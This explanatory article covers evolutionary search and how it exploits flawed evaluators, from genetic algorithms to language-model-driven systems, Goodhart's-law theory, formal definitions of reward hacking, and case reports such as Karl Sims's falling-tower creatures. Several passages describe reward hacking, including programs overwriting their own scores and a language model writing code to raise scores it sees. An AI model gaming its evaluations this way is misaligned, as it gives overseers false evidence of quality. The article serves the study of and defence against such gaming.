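# How evolutionary search exploits the criteria used to evaluate it

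## How evolutionary search works and why it is used

Evolutionary search is a family of optimisation methods modelled on biological evolution. A computer holds a set of candidate solutions, called the population. It scores each candidate, keeps the better ones, makes altered copies of them, and then scores the copies. Researchers have worked on these methods since the 1960s, mostly for problems where a good answer is much easier to recognise than to construct. Examples include timetables, antenna shapes, robot controllers and, more recently, computer programs.

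The fitness function is the rule that turns a candidate's performance into the number used for selection. The evaluator is everything used to run a candidate and return that number, including any code, test data, simulator or physical rig. Selection acts only on the number. If the number doesn't match the intended goal, which is what the designer wants from a candidate, candidates that score well because of the mismatch survive alongside the good ones, and often ahead of them. Evaluation gaming is a general name for selection producing such candidates. Other names for it in the literature are reward hacking, objective hacking and specification gaming.

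### The loop on a small example

Suppose the goal is a string of eight bits with as many ones as possible, and the search starts from four random strings, 10010110, 11010010, 00110000 and 01000001. Counting the ones gives scores of 4, 4, 2 and 2. Selection drops the two strings that scored 2. Variation then makes new strings from the two that remain. Cutting both in the middle and swapping their second halves (crossover) gives 10010010, which scores 3, and 11010110, which scores 5. Flipping the third bit of 11010110 (mutation) gives 11110110, which scores 6. The next round starts from the best strings so far, and before long the population contains a string of eight ones. Many of the changes make a string worse, but the search works as long as some changes help and the score identifies them.

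Candidates can also be lists of numbers. One well-known geometry problem is to place a fixed number of circles in a square, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. A candidate is a list of centres and radii, a mutation slightly changes a few of the numbers, and the evaluator adds up the radii. Unlike the count of ones in the bit-string problem, which measures the goal exactly, the sum of the radii measures the goal only if the evaluator also rejects overlapping circles, and it has to check for overlaps using rounded numbers.

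### The main families

Genetic algorithms, which John Holland described in a 1975 book, are the version closest to the bit-string example. According to Sörensen (2013), in *Metaheuristics*, the standard procedure is to generate random solutions, pick parents while favoring those with high fitness, combine them by crossover, and mutate some of the results to keep the population varied. According to early theory, crossover would find and combine the good parts of different solutions. Sörensen notes that this worked only when a problem had such separable parts and crossover and mutation did not keep destroying them.

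Genetic programming applies the same method to programs. John Koza's 1992 book made it widely known. Programs are usually represented as trees, with operations such as "add" or "if" at the branching points and inputs at the tips. Crossover swaps a branch of one tree for a branch of another, and the evaluator runs each resulting program on test inputs. Most random edits damage a program, so much of the computation goes to useless candidates.

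Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel began developing evolution strategies in Berlin in the mid-1960s and set them out in books in the 1970s. These strategies search over lists of numbers, such as the dimensions of a machine part. They perturb the numbers at random and move them towards the perturbations that scored well. In a simple variant, the (μ + 1) strategy, the computer keeps μ solutions, creates another, and discards the worst of the μ + 1.

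Swarm methods use shared information instead of inheritance. In ant colony optimisation, which Marco Dorigo introduced in 1992, many simple agents build solutions piece by piece, for instance a delivery route leg by leg. A shared memory, the "pheromone", records which pieces turn up in good solutions and makes later agents more likely to use them. In particle swarm optimisation, each candidate is a point that moves through the space of possible settings, drawn towards its own best past position and the best position others have found. Because candidates have no offspring, these methods are not strictly evolutionary, but they depend on the score just as heavily.

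### Reasons for using it, and where the analogy with nature fails

Evolutionary search is attractive largely because it needs no gradient. Most machine learning uses calculus to work out how a small change in each parameter would affect the score, then adjusts the parameters in the direction that improves it. This requires a score that varies smoothly, and many scores do not, such as whether a program passes a test or whether a robot reaches a door without falling over. Evolutionary search can work with any evaluation that returns a number. Exact algorithms guarantee the best possible solution, but they are a poor alternative for hard combinatorial problems. Sörensen points out that many of these problems will probably remain beyond exact algorithms however fast computers become.

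Evolutionary search is also easy to run in parallel because candidates in the same round do not depend on one another. A hundred machines can score a hundred of them at once. A population can also pursue several approaches at once. A search that improves a single solution tends to stop at a local optimum, a solution that every small change makes worse even though better ones exist elsewhere. In a varied population, a mediocre but unusual candidate may survive long enough for its descendants to reach a better solution.

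In nature, variation and selection produced eyes, wings and immune systems without a designer. This is decent evidence that the loop can build intricate things, but weaker evidence about what it can build in a few thousand rounds on a computer.

The analogy also fails in a way that matters for evaluation gaming, because natural selection has no goal that an organism could miss while scoring well. An organism's fitness is its success in leaving descendants. A cuckoo that lays its eggs in another bird's nest has not cheated natural selection, since nobody intended cuckoos to raise their own chicks. Evolutionary search is closer to breeding, where somebody has a purpose and the measurement only stands in for it. A breeder who wants healthy, productive cows but selects on first-year milk yield may get cows that produce a lot of milk in the first year and go lame in the third. The inventiveness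 of nature is therefore a poor reason to trust an evolved design, because natural selection had no purpose to get wrong.

Sörensen criticises the metaphors themselves, arguing that most of the "novel" methods named after animals and other natural or human processes are not new. His main example is harmony search, which describes optimisation in the vocabulary of jazz musicians. He finds compelling Dennis Weyland's analysis that harmony search is a special case of the (μ + 1) evolution strategy, which was published almost 30 years earlier. Sörensen and a colleague also reviewed many metaphor-based methods for designing water networks, and found that none could beat a simple heuristic that takes one paragraph to explain. New metaphor-based algorithms have continued to appear since. Camacho-Villalón, Stützle and Dorigo (2026), in *Beyond metaphors*, put the number published at over 500, and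 describe the "grey wolf optimiser" as remarkably close to particle swarm optimisation.

Both critiques accept that the early methods, including evolutionary algorithms, simulated annealing (modelled on the cooling of metal) and ant colony optimisation, brought new ideas. Dorigo has an obvious interest in ant colony optimisation, but Sörensen makes the same exception. Naming a method after a new animal gives no reason to expect it to behave differently under a flawed fitness function, though differences in how it selects and varies candidates might. Researchers can also select on a score, using variations they produce themselves. Sörensen describes some who tune their method separately for each benchmark problem, and even choose the random seed that gives the best result, because journals publish papers that win on benchmarks.

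### Language models as the source of variation

Language-model-driven evolution uses the same loop as genetic programming, but a language model generates the edits. A model trained on large amounts of code can propose edits that usually run and often make sense, whereas random edits mostly break the program.

In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) applied FunSearch, Google DeepMind's evolutionary search system, to the cap set problem, which is to find the largest possible set of points, in a grid with three positions along each of n dimensions, such that no three points lie on a line. They wrote a fixed skeleton, a short program that starts with an empty set and adds points in order of priority, skipping any point that would complete a line. The language model could change only the function that computes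 the priority. The evaluator ran the whole program and returned the size of the set. The search started with a function that gave every point the same priority and found one that produces 512 points in eight dimensions, more than anyone had found before.

FunSearch discards any program that crashes, runs too long or returns an invalid result, and stores the rest in a database with their scores. To make a new program, it draws two stored ones, favouring high scores and short code, puts them in the prompt in order of score, and has the model write the next version. The database is divided into separate islands to protect variety. At intervals, FunSearch empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each with a copy of a top program from a surviving island, so the descendants of one successful program can spread widely (takeover), whatever the reason for its success.

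The cap set work took on the order of a million samples from the model, and a typical run used 15 copies of the model and 150 evaluators in parallel. It is less clear how much the model contributed. According to *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024), the FunSearch team reported that genetic algorithms with random mutations failed to find the same admissible sets, which mathematicians use to build large cap sets. This suggests that the model helped, but the system's own developers ran the comparison.

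AlphaEvolve, the successor, works on a larger scale. FunSearch evolved one Python function of up to 20 lines or so and needed an evaluator that finished within about 20 minutes on a single processor. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a system that edits hundreds of lines in any programming language, can wait hours for a score, and gets by with thousands of samples instead of millions. The user marks the blocks of code that may change with special comment lines and supplies a function that returns one or more numbers to maximise. Everything outside the marked blocks stays fixed. In each round the system does the following:

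1. It draws a parent program from the database, together with some others as inspiration.
2. It builds a prompt from these programs and their scores.
3. The language model replies with edits, each giving a passage to find and the text to put in its place.
4. The system applies the edits, and the evaluator runs the new program, usually on cheap tests first and on expensive ones only if it passes.
5. The new program goes into the database with its results.

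The database combines islands with a scheme based on MAP-Elites, which keeps the best candidate of each of many different kinds.

Novikov and colleagues report that the system found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices using 48 multiplications. The best previous method, derived from a 1969 algorithm, needed 49. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, the system matched the best known result in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. For example, it raised the best known sum of radii in a circle-packing problem from 2.6340 to 2.6358.

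Both teams present the evaluator as the safeguard against the model's mistakes. Romera-Paredes and colleagues write that it "guards against confabulations and incorrect ideas", but it catches only the mistakes it checks for. In the matrix work, the AlphaEvolve team had to anticipate that an almost correct algorithm could pass as exact, so they wrote the evaluator to round every entry of a proposed solution to the nearest whole or half number before judging it.

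### How people use it in 2026

AlphaEvolve is now a commercial product. Google offered it as a private preview from December 2025 and opened it to all its cloud customers on 9 July 2026 (Beyer, *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*, 2026). A customer supplies a starting program and an evaluator, which runs on the customer's own machines. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) lists uses in chip design, genomics, warehouse routing and demand forecasting. The payments company Klarna reports that it doubled the throughput of a large training pipeline after a search through nearly 6,000 candidate programs. The retailer Coolblue cut its forecasting error by over 5% with a fitness function that combined short-term and long-term accuracy and strictly penalized forecasts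 that were too low, to avoid empty shelves. These are claims by Google and its customers, and InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* (2026) points out that the announcement contained no independent benchmarks.

Open-source systems outside Google, including OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and CodeEvolve, follow the same design and differ mainly in how they choose parents and maintain variety. *AgentDiscover* (2026) replaces the fixed loop with a coding agent that runs the search, while the evaluator still supplies the score. As *EvoMaestro* (2026) explains, these methods apply only when a program can express the solution and a sufficiently reliable metric can score it automatically.

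Whether evolution itself improves results is less settled than the list of users suggests. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, replayed 600 logged runs of three methods on five tasks. Methods are usually compared on the same number of candidate programs, which gave evolution roughly six times the computing budget of independent sampling, in which the model makes many separate attempts. After they equalised the budgets and removed candidates that exploited the scorer, evolution led by 5% or less in 12 of 15 pairings of task and method. It led by 23 to 28% in the other three, all on one task. The study covered only five tasks, and the size of the lead also varied with the model. Still, a high score alone doesn't show that evolution works, because it may reflect a larger computing budget or an exploited scorer. Simple set-ups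 can also perform well. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) reports ten new packing records for 28 dollars from a single script that keeps only the current best program and checks results with an independent verifier.

### Exploits, overfitting and valid surprises

An exploit is a candidate that scores well because of a gap between the score and the intended goal. InfoQ warns customers that the search "will exploit anything the evaluator fails to measure", for example by producing fast code that is subtly wrong. This slightly overstates the problem, since a search can only exploit gaps that its variations happen to reach.

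Suppose a search is packing circles into a square, and the evaluator accepts overlaps of up to a millionth of the square's side to allow for rounding errors. If the search enlarges all the circles in a true packing until each overlaps its neighbours by slightly less than that limit, the tolerance lets the result score higher than the original, even though it is no longer a true packing.

Overfitting is a different failure. Suppose the candidates are programs that should pack any number of circles, and the evaluator tests them on 20, 25 and 30. A program might do very well on those numbers and badly on 27. Its packings of 20, 25 and 30 circles are valid, but its method does not work as well for other numbers. *Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes* (2026), a mathematical paper that used FunSearch, remarks that programs evolved for fixed instances of a problem tend not to generalise well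 to others. This is not a problem for a mathematician who wants a single record-breaking object.

Some surprising results look wrong but are valid. Suppose the designer expects neat rows of similar circles, but the search returns a lopsided arrangement of a few large circles with tiny ones in the corners. If exact arithmetic confirms that nothing overlaps and the sum of the radii is higher, the designer has what they wanted. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) give a famous example from reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from a reward signal. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move so odd that some players thought its operator had made a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game. Winning was both the score and the goal, so there was no gap between them to exploit. Dharna and colleagues stress that the same optimisation process produces both breakthroughs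 and exploits, so they cannot be distinguished by strangeness alone.

The distinction affects which check will help. A held-out test, one that played no part in selection, catches the program that fails on 27 circles. It won't catch the swollen circles if it uses the same overlap check, because they would pass that check for any number of circles. Catching them requires a stricter evaluator or a person who inspects the results.

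Some cases are borderline. A program that stores the answers to the test problems and prints them on request will fail on new problems, as an overfitted program does, but it never solved even the old ones. This counts as an exploit if the designer wanted a general method, but it is hard to say what the program did wrong if the designer wanted only those answers and did not care where they came from. Designers often discover what they wanted only when a candidate violates it, so any count of exploits depends partly on how carefully they wrote down the goal beforehand.

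## What theory predicts when selection follows an imperfect score

In a simple model, a candidate's score is its true quality plus an error. True quality is how well the candidate serves the intended goal. The error is everything else that affects the score, including luck in a noisy test and extra points gained through an exploit. Repeating the test averages out luck, but an exploit usually adds the same points each time.

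### The best of many candidates

Suppose quality and error are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score, their sum, then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The best of 10 candidates scores on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, or about 2.18. Quality and error vary equally, so on average each accounts for half of that, and the winner's expected quality is about 1.09. The best of 1,000 candidates scores on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, or about 4.58, of which about 2.29 is quality and the rest error.

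Harder selection therefore still improves true quality in this model. The winner among 1,000 is about twice as good as the winner among 10, but its score also exceeds its true quality by twice as much. Selecting directly on true quality would have found a candidate at 3.24 among the 1,000.

Animal breeders have long used the same arithmetic in the equation R = h²S, where R is the real gain, S is the measured advantage of the selected animals, and h² is the share of the variation in the measurement that reflects heritable differences. In the example, h² is one half. If the error had a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 1, h² would be 0.8, and the best of 1,000 would score about 3.62 with a quality of about 2.90. Miller and Goldberg, in *Genetic Algorithms, Tournament Selection, and the Effects of Noise*, similarly used the statistics of ranked random draws to predict how strongly a genetic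 algorithm selects.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, tested the model on language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the language model wrote four new versions, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current version on a small set of test questions. Hu and Tang compared the final score with accuracy on 600 held-out questions. The score was 13 to 20 percentage points too high with 16 test questions and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. For changes kept in the first round with 16 questions, the average overstatement was 9.1 points, compared with a predicted 9.0, though the prediction was off by several points in individual settings.

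### Finding a rare exploit

An exploit's error can be far larger than a normal distribution makes likely. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 is an exploit that outscores every legitimate candidate but has only average true quality, which is 0 on this scale. The chance that N independent evaluations include at least one exploit is 1 − 0.999^N. For 1,000 evaluations that is about 63%, and for the nearly 6,000 programs in Klarna's search it would be over 99%. Combining this probability with the normal model gives the following expected quality for the winner.

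| Candidates scored | Chance of at least one exploit | Winner's expected quality if no exploits exist | Winner's expected quality with exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.77 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 2.29 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 2.72 | 0.00 |

Searching harder helps at first and then erases the gain, while the winning score rises throughout. The exploit does not need an absurdly high score to cause this, because the chance that any of 1,000 honest candidates scores above 6 is only about 1%.

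### How an exploit takes over a population

A search that keeps and copies its winners needs to find an exploit only once. In a two-way tournament, the computer draws two candidates at random and copies the higher-scoring one into the next generation. If a share x of the population uses the exploit and outscores the rest, a candidate without it is copied only when both draws lack it, which happens with probability (1 − x)². The expected share of exploits in the next generation is therefore 1 − (1 − x)². Starting from 1%, that share reaches 15% after four generations, 47% after six and over 99% after nine.

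Goldberg and Deb, in *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*, derived this formula and extended it to larger tournaments, where the number of draws replaces the exponent 2. With one initial copy in a population of 1,000, their approximation gives about 13 generations for two-way tournaments and about 4 for ten-way ones. They caution that these figures describe only selection from a fixed set of candidates, while a real genetic algorithm also has to discover good candidates.

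The calculation assumes that the exploit beats everything else and that its copies are faithful. If an honest candidate later scores higher, the same formula describes how that candidate spreads. If variation turns a tenth of the exploit's copies back into honest candidates, the share of exploits levels off at about 89%. If it turns back half or more, the exploit dies out under two-way tournaments, because selection at most doubles its numbers in each generation. With larger tournaments, the exploit can survive heavier losses.

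In genetic programming, good programs spread widely even though crossover often breaks programs. *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations* (2017) found that the share of programs with the maximum score rose quickly towards 100% and then typically hovered slightly below it. *On Steady-State Evolutionary Algorithms and Selective Pressure* (2021) analyses a method that adds one candidate at a time. It proves that when the best candidate has a large enough lead, the population fills with its descendants, which need not be exact copies but score at least as well as it does. Auditors have since observed an exploit taking over a population of evolved programs.

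The formula also gives only the expected share. A lone exploit in a population of 1,000 has about a 14% chance of never being drawn for a two-way tournament and so vanishing in the first generation. Biologists call such random changes genetic drift, and Gulayeva, Borrego-Díaz and Sancho-Caparrini (2025), in *Analysis of selection noise in genetic algorithms*, measure it for the common selection methods. Many systems always carry their highest-scoring candidate forward, which protects it from drift whether it is a good solution or an exploit. Evolution strategies that average over many perturbations copy no single winner, so they may offer a partial remedy.

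### Why the tail of the error matters

The normal model and the rare exploit lead to opposite advice about searching harder because they differ in the tail of the error, meaning how quickly errors become rare as they get larger.

In the normal model, a candidate with a score of 6 could have a quality of 3 and an error of 3, or a quality of 0 and an error of 6. The normal curve falls off so steeply that two moderately unusual values are far more likely than one extraordinary one, so a very high score is good evidence of high quality. The result is different if the chance of an error above x is 1/x² when x is large. An error above 100 then occurs once in 10,000 candidates, while normally distributed quality above 4 occurs only about once in 32,000. Almost all candidates that score over 100 are therefore ordinary candidates with huge errors.

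Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove general versions of both results. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve. If error is heavy-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, the expected quality of candidates above a score threshold falls back to the population average as the threshold rises, so very hard selection may achieve nothing. If the error's tail is instead lighter than any exponential and quality has no upper limit, expected quality rises without bound.

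Selecting on the score could be worse than not selecting at all only if large errors tend to come with low quality. If error and quality are independent, a high score is never evidence of below-average quality. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption. If quality has variance a, error has variance b, and their covariance is c, then when both are normally distributed, the quality of top candidates is roughly a fraction (a + c)/(a + b + 2c) of the score. They assume that quality varies more than error, which guarantees that the fraction is positive. Without that condition it can be negative. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, for example, each extra point of score comes with a quarter of a point less quality. They also construct a heavy-tailed case in which the largest errors go with the lowest quality, and selection drives quality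 down to its minimum.

Light-tailed error does not guarantee that hard selection will raise quality if the error depends on quality. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which quality is normal with standard deviation 1. Candidates of middling quality, between −1 and 1, have normal errors with standard deviation 2, and all others have no error. The error averages zero at every level of quality, but the very highest scores still come from middling candidates, because an error of 8 is much more common than a quality of 8. Under hard selection, expected quality therefore falls back to 0.

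There is not much evidence on whether real errors have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which are programs trained to score a language model's answers, and found scores mostly consistent with light tails. Yet earlier work had found that optimizing such scores too far makes the answers worse, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in those experiments were not independent of quality. A program evaluator may well behave differently from a reward model, since one bug can sometimes add an arbitrarily large number to the score. Capping the score removes the infinite tail, but an exploit that reaches the cap still outscores a legitimate candidate below it.

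### Goodhart's law and its variants

These results are often discussed under the name Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its popular form in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant argue in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) that the name covers at least four mechanisms.

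Regressional Goodhart is the normal model above. Selecting on any inexact measure also selects for its error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this apparently the easiest form to beat, because a designer who knows the size of the error can discount the scores. In the worked example, the designer would halve every score. This corrects the designer's expectations but doesn't change which candidate comes first, so it helps mainly with decisions such as whether to replace the current version at all. Even for that decision, Hu and Tang found that, over whole runs, a rule using such discounts did no better than keeping whichever version scored higher.

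Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes candidates into a region where the usual relation between measure and goal no longer holds. The measure may have been a simplification that was good enough for ordinary cases, or the relation itself may change beyond some point, as when the wind blows harder than a gauge can register. In circle packing, for example, an overlap tolerance of a millionth has practically no effect on the ranking of crude packings, whose sums of radii differ by hundredths, but it can decide the winner near the record, where rival packings differ by millionths. A designer who tested the evaluator only on crude packings would not see this effect.

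Causal Goodhart occurs when an intervention breaks the link between measure and goal. One of Manheim and Garrabrant's examples is a teacher who changes students' grades, which doesn't teach them anything. Another is someone who uses wind measurements to choose a site for windmills, then builds so many that they alter the wind.

In adversarial Goodhart, another agent with different goals exploits the measure. In the standard, possibly apocryphal story, British authorities in India paid for dead cobras, which encouraged people to breed them.

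Manheim and Garrabrant name evolutionary selection as one form of the selection pressure that produces the regressional and extremal kinds. The causal and adversarial kinds describe evolutionary search less well. An evolved program that overwrites its own stored score has the same effect as the teacher who changes the grades, but the designer didn't make that change, and a random mutation has no goals that would make it an adversary. A language model that sees earlier scores in its prompt and writes code to raise them is closer to the adversarial case, whether or not it has goals. The labels matter mainly because the remedies differ. More test data reduces regressional error, for instance, but doesn't stop a program from overwriting its score.

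### When a proxy cannot be hacked

Goodhart's law describes a tendency, whereas Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a measure is safe no matter how a search uses it. Their setting is reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions and a reward function assigns points to them. They call two reward functions hackable, for a given environment and set of policies, if the set contains two policies that the functions rank in opposite orders. Formally, there must be policies π and π′ in the set such that J₁(π) < J₁(π′) while J₂(π) > J₂(π′), where J₁ and J₂ are the expected totals under the two functions. A pair that ties under either function does not meet this condition. If one function is the true reward, the other is a proxy for it, and no such pair exists, then switching to a policy that scores higher on the proxy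 can never make the true result worse.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that gives a point each for the attic and bedroom but none for the kitchen is unhackable, because it never scores one set of rooms above another that the owner values more. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen. A proxy that gives every room one point can be unhackable even when the rooms differ in value, for example when the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, that proxy is hackable, because it scores the attic and bedroom together (worth 2.5) above the kitchen alone.

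Randomised policies make safety much harder to obtain. Suppose three policies are truly worth 0, 1 and 3, and the proxy scores them 0, 2 and 3, which puts them in the same order. Now add a policy that tosses a coin at the start and follows either the worst or the best of them. Its expected value is 1.5 on both measures, so it is better than the middle policy, but the proxy ranks it lower. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if the set of policies contains an open set (roughly, if around some policy every small change in the action probabilities is also allowed), an unhackable proxy must either rank all the policies exactly as the true reward does or give them all the same score. Considering only policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy does not help.

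For a finite set of policies, the result reverses. If at least two policies differ in how often they take each action in each state, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to that reward. Both theorems assume finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current step.

A search over programs of limited length has a finite set of candidates, so the impossibility result does not rule out a safe score for it. A correct proof checker can provide such a score. If the goal is a short valid proof and all invalid proofs are equally worthless, a pass-or-fail score ignores length but never ranks a worse proof above a better one. For most engineering goals, nobody knows how to write a safe score, and the theorem is little help in finding one.

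Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict. A pair of functions counts as hackable even if they differ only on an excellent behaviour with a low proxy score, which a search would be unlikely to find. A hackable pair also won't necessarily lead to hacking. They cite an experiment by Pan and colleagues, who deliberately built flawed rewards for nine settings and saw hacking in five.

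*Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead defines reward hacking by its outcome. It starts with a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some base policy, such as typical human driving. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. This definition is easier to apply to a finished run, but it excludes some exploits. A packing with illegally enlarged circles might still be far better than the packing the search started from, once someone shrinks the circles to fit.

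### From the models to real evolution

The 63% figure is based on the assumption that evaluations are independent, but evolved candidates are related to one another. Suppose that 1% of runs enter a region where a tenth of all candidates are exploits, and that the other runs never find one. The average rate is still one in 1,000, but the chance that a given run finds an exploit is 1% instead of 63%. The runs that do enter the region find exploits almost immediately and keep finding them. The average rate across many runs is therefore a poor predictor of the risk in any single run.

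Related candidates also share errors. In Hu and Tang's experiments, roughly half of the error variance in the measured gains was common to all the candidates in a round, because the loop compared them all with the same current version on the same questions. A shared error cannot change which candidate comes first in the round, but it can make the whole round look better or worse than the current version. Once a version with a score inflated by luck is in place, later candidates have to beat that inflated score. This may be why the gains from changes kept in later rounds were overstated by less than the simple model predicts, at 5.2 points against 9.7 with 16 questions. A version that exploits the scoring would block real improvements for a similar reason, and a retest wouldn't dislodge it because its advantage is not luck.

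Partial credit, by contrast, can make exploits much easier to find than their rarity suggests. Richard Dawkins's "weasel" program of 1986 is a well-known illustration of step-by-step selection. *How Information Evolves* (2026) describes it as evolving random strings towards a fixed phrase from Shakespeare by scoring how close each one comes. Guessing all 28 characters at once, from 26 letters and a space, would take on the order of 10⁴⁰ attempts, but keeping each partial match makes the task easy.

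The same applies to an exploit that needs ten particular changes, where one variation in 100 makes the next change correctly. The search needs about 1,000 variations if the score rises after every change, but about 10²⁰ if only the complete set raises the score and all ten changes have to appear together. Swollen circles are easy to find because each slight overlap adds slightly to the sum of the radii. Random mutation will almost never find an exploit that requires guessing a long password before the score rises, though a language model that can read the password in the code might. So the smooth scores that make legitimate search efficient can also lead it to an exploit, and a designer who gives less partial credit to prevent this will also slow legitimate progress.

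An imperfect score can keep tracking the goal under strong selection, depending on how its errors are distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, calculated how selective a search can be before the score stops tracking the goal among the top candidates. If score and goal have a correlation of 0.99 over all candidates and the errors are normally distributed, their approximation allows selection down to roughly the best one in 50 billion. With heavy-tailed errors, their rule of thumb for the same correlation is to be no more selective than the top 14%. A small trial on ordinary candidates would not distinguish the two scores, because they have the same correlation with the goal and differ in errors too rare for the trial to include.

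## Case reports from simulated worlds and games

For decades, most evidence that real searches find exploits consisted of stories researchers told one another at conferences and in lab meetings. Researchers seldom published these stories, because an exploit usually got in the way of the question they were studying, and papers by convention describe the experiment that finally worked. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected such stories in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* so that the stories would not be lost as people left the field.

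Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2020) is a collection of anecdotes published in the journal *Artificial Life*. In an interview for Software Engineering Daily's *Digital Evolution* (2018), Jeff Clune, one of the organisers, credits the idea for the collection to Elizabeth Ostrowski, a member of his former lab at Michigan State University. The organisers asked for stories on mailing lists, offered co-authorship to anyone whose story they accepted, and chose from more than 90 submissions. The first version had 27 anecdotes, and the latest preprint, from November 2019, has 32 under 27 headings.

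The collection has four categories. "Selection gone wild" covers measures that rewarded something other than what the researcher wanted, and "unintended debugging" covers faults in software or hardware. "Exceeded expectations" covers valid solutions nobody had foreseen, and "convergence with biology" covers resemblances to living things, such as parasites among self-copying programs. Only 11 of the 27 headings are in the first two categories, so most of the collection is not about exploits.

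Babak Hodjat's system evolved a valid solution that at first looked like an exploit. It had to evolve rules for forwarding the right input signal, and the set it produced seemed too small for the task. The experimenters suspected a bug in the scoring, but the rules gave the right answer in every possible case. The set could be so small because the rules relied on the order in which the software evaluated them.

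Lehman and colleagues group all cases of a mismatched measure together. When choosing a remedy, it helps to separate out the cases where the test differed from normal conditions in a way that could affect a candidate's behaviour.

### Badly chosen measures

In work published in 1994, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, with small neural networks that drove their joints. He wanted creatures that could move across the ground, and scored each one on its average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. The early populations evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over. Some added a somersault, which kept them moving longer.

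A real tower also moves sideways when it falls, so this was not a simulator error. If the score tracks the centre of mass, a thin falling tower of height h moves it sideways by about h/2, so a ten-metre tower averages half a metre per second over ten seconds without moving a joint. Each increase in height raises the score a little, whereas walking scores little until several joints move in a coordinated way. Sims changed the test to run first with no muscle forces or friction, and to score movement only after the creature's centre of mass stopped sinking. He later used the same settling period in contests between creatures for control of a cube, where falling onto the cube would have been an easy way to win.

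Peter Krcah had similar trouble with jumping, in a different simulator. He first scored the greatest height a creature's centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but some produced tall towers that scored well by standing still. He then scored the greatest height reached by the block that had started closest to the ground. Some creatures now did almost ten times better. When Krcah watched them, he saw a long pole with a heavy "head", which kicked off the ground, fell head first and swung its foot into the air. The fall would have scored almost nothing if he had measured whichever part was lowest at each moment, because some part of the creature was always near the ground.

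A measure can also omit requirements that experts take for granted. Christian Gagné and colleagues evolved a lens system that outperformed two published designs by a factor of two and met every formal requirement, but one of its lenses was over 20 metres thick. Marc Schoenauer and colleagues tried to infer underground rock layers from the echoes of controlled explosions, using a standard geological criterion as the score. The search found layouts with very high scores, but an expert said that nobody with the slightest experience of seismic data could take them for solutions.

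William Punch used evolutionary search to help physicists look for a new low-energy arrangement of carbon atoms. Their energy model was well tested, but the search put all the atoms at the same point, where the model gave a very low energy. The physicists patched the model to forbid this, and the next search found arrangements that broke a different physical law. They then ended the collaboration. This is an example of extremal Goodhart because the model worked for ordinary arrangements but failed for ones that no physicist would have thought to check.

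A measure that describes current candidates correctly can still favour the wrong ones in the long run. When Clune, Misevic and others let digital organisms evolve their own mutation rates, the populations almost always switched mutation off, although many researchers had expected them to tune the rate to the problem. Most mutations are harmful, so a lineage without them does better on average in the short run, but it stops improving. Lehman and colleagues note that the effect disappears when selection does not require short-term gains.

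### Faults in the simulator or game

When Sims evolved creatures for swimming speed, some moved by twitching small body parts very fast. His simulator at first used the Euler method, which calculates motion in short steps and treats speeds as constant within each one. The resulting errors are small for ordinary movements but build up in rapid ones, which let these creatures swim impossibly fast. Sims patched the fault, and his published system uses a more accurate method that estimates its error and adjusts the step size accordingly.

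Nick Cheney and colleagues encountered a related fault when evolving soft robots to travel across the ground. To save computing time, their simulator took longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. The robots evolved to have only a few cells, and the time steps became so long that their lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then pushed these cells out, and the repeated pushes made the robots vibrate and drift quickly. The researchers increased the damping at ground contact, raised the minimum robot size and changed how the simulator chose its time steps.

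*Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers for Physically Simulated Creatures* (2001), which covers attempts to repeat Sims's work on ordinary PCs, points out faults in off-the-shelf physics engines. In the video game NERO, players put up walls so that their evolving robots would learn to walk around them, but the robots evolved a wiggle that took them straight up the walls. The developers traced this to a little-known bug in the commercial game engine and fixed it.

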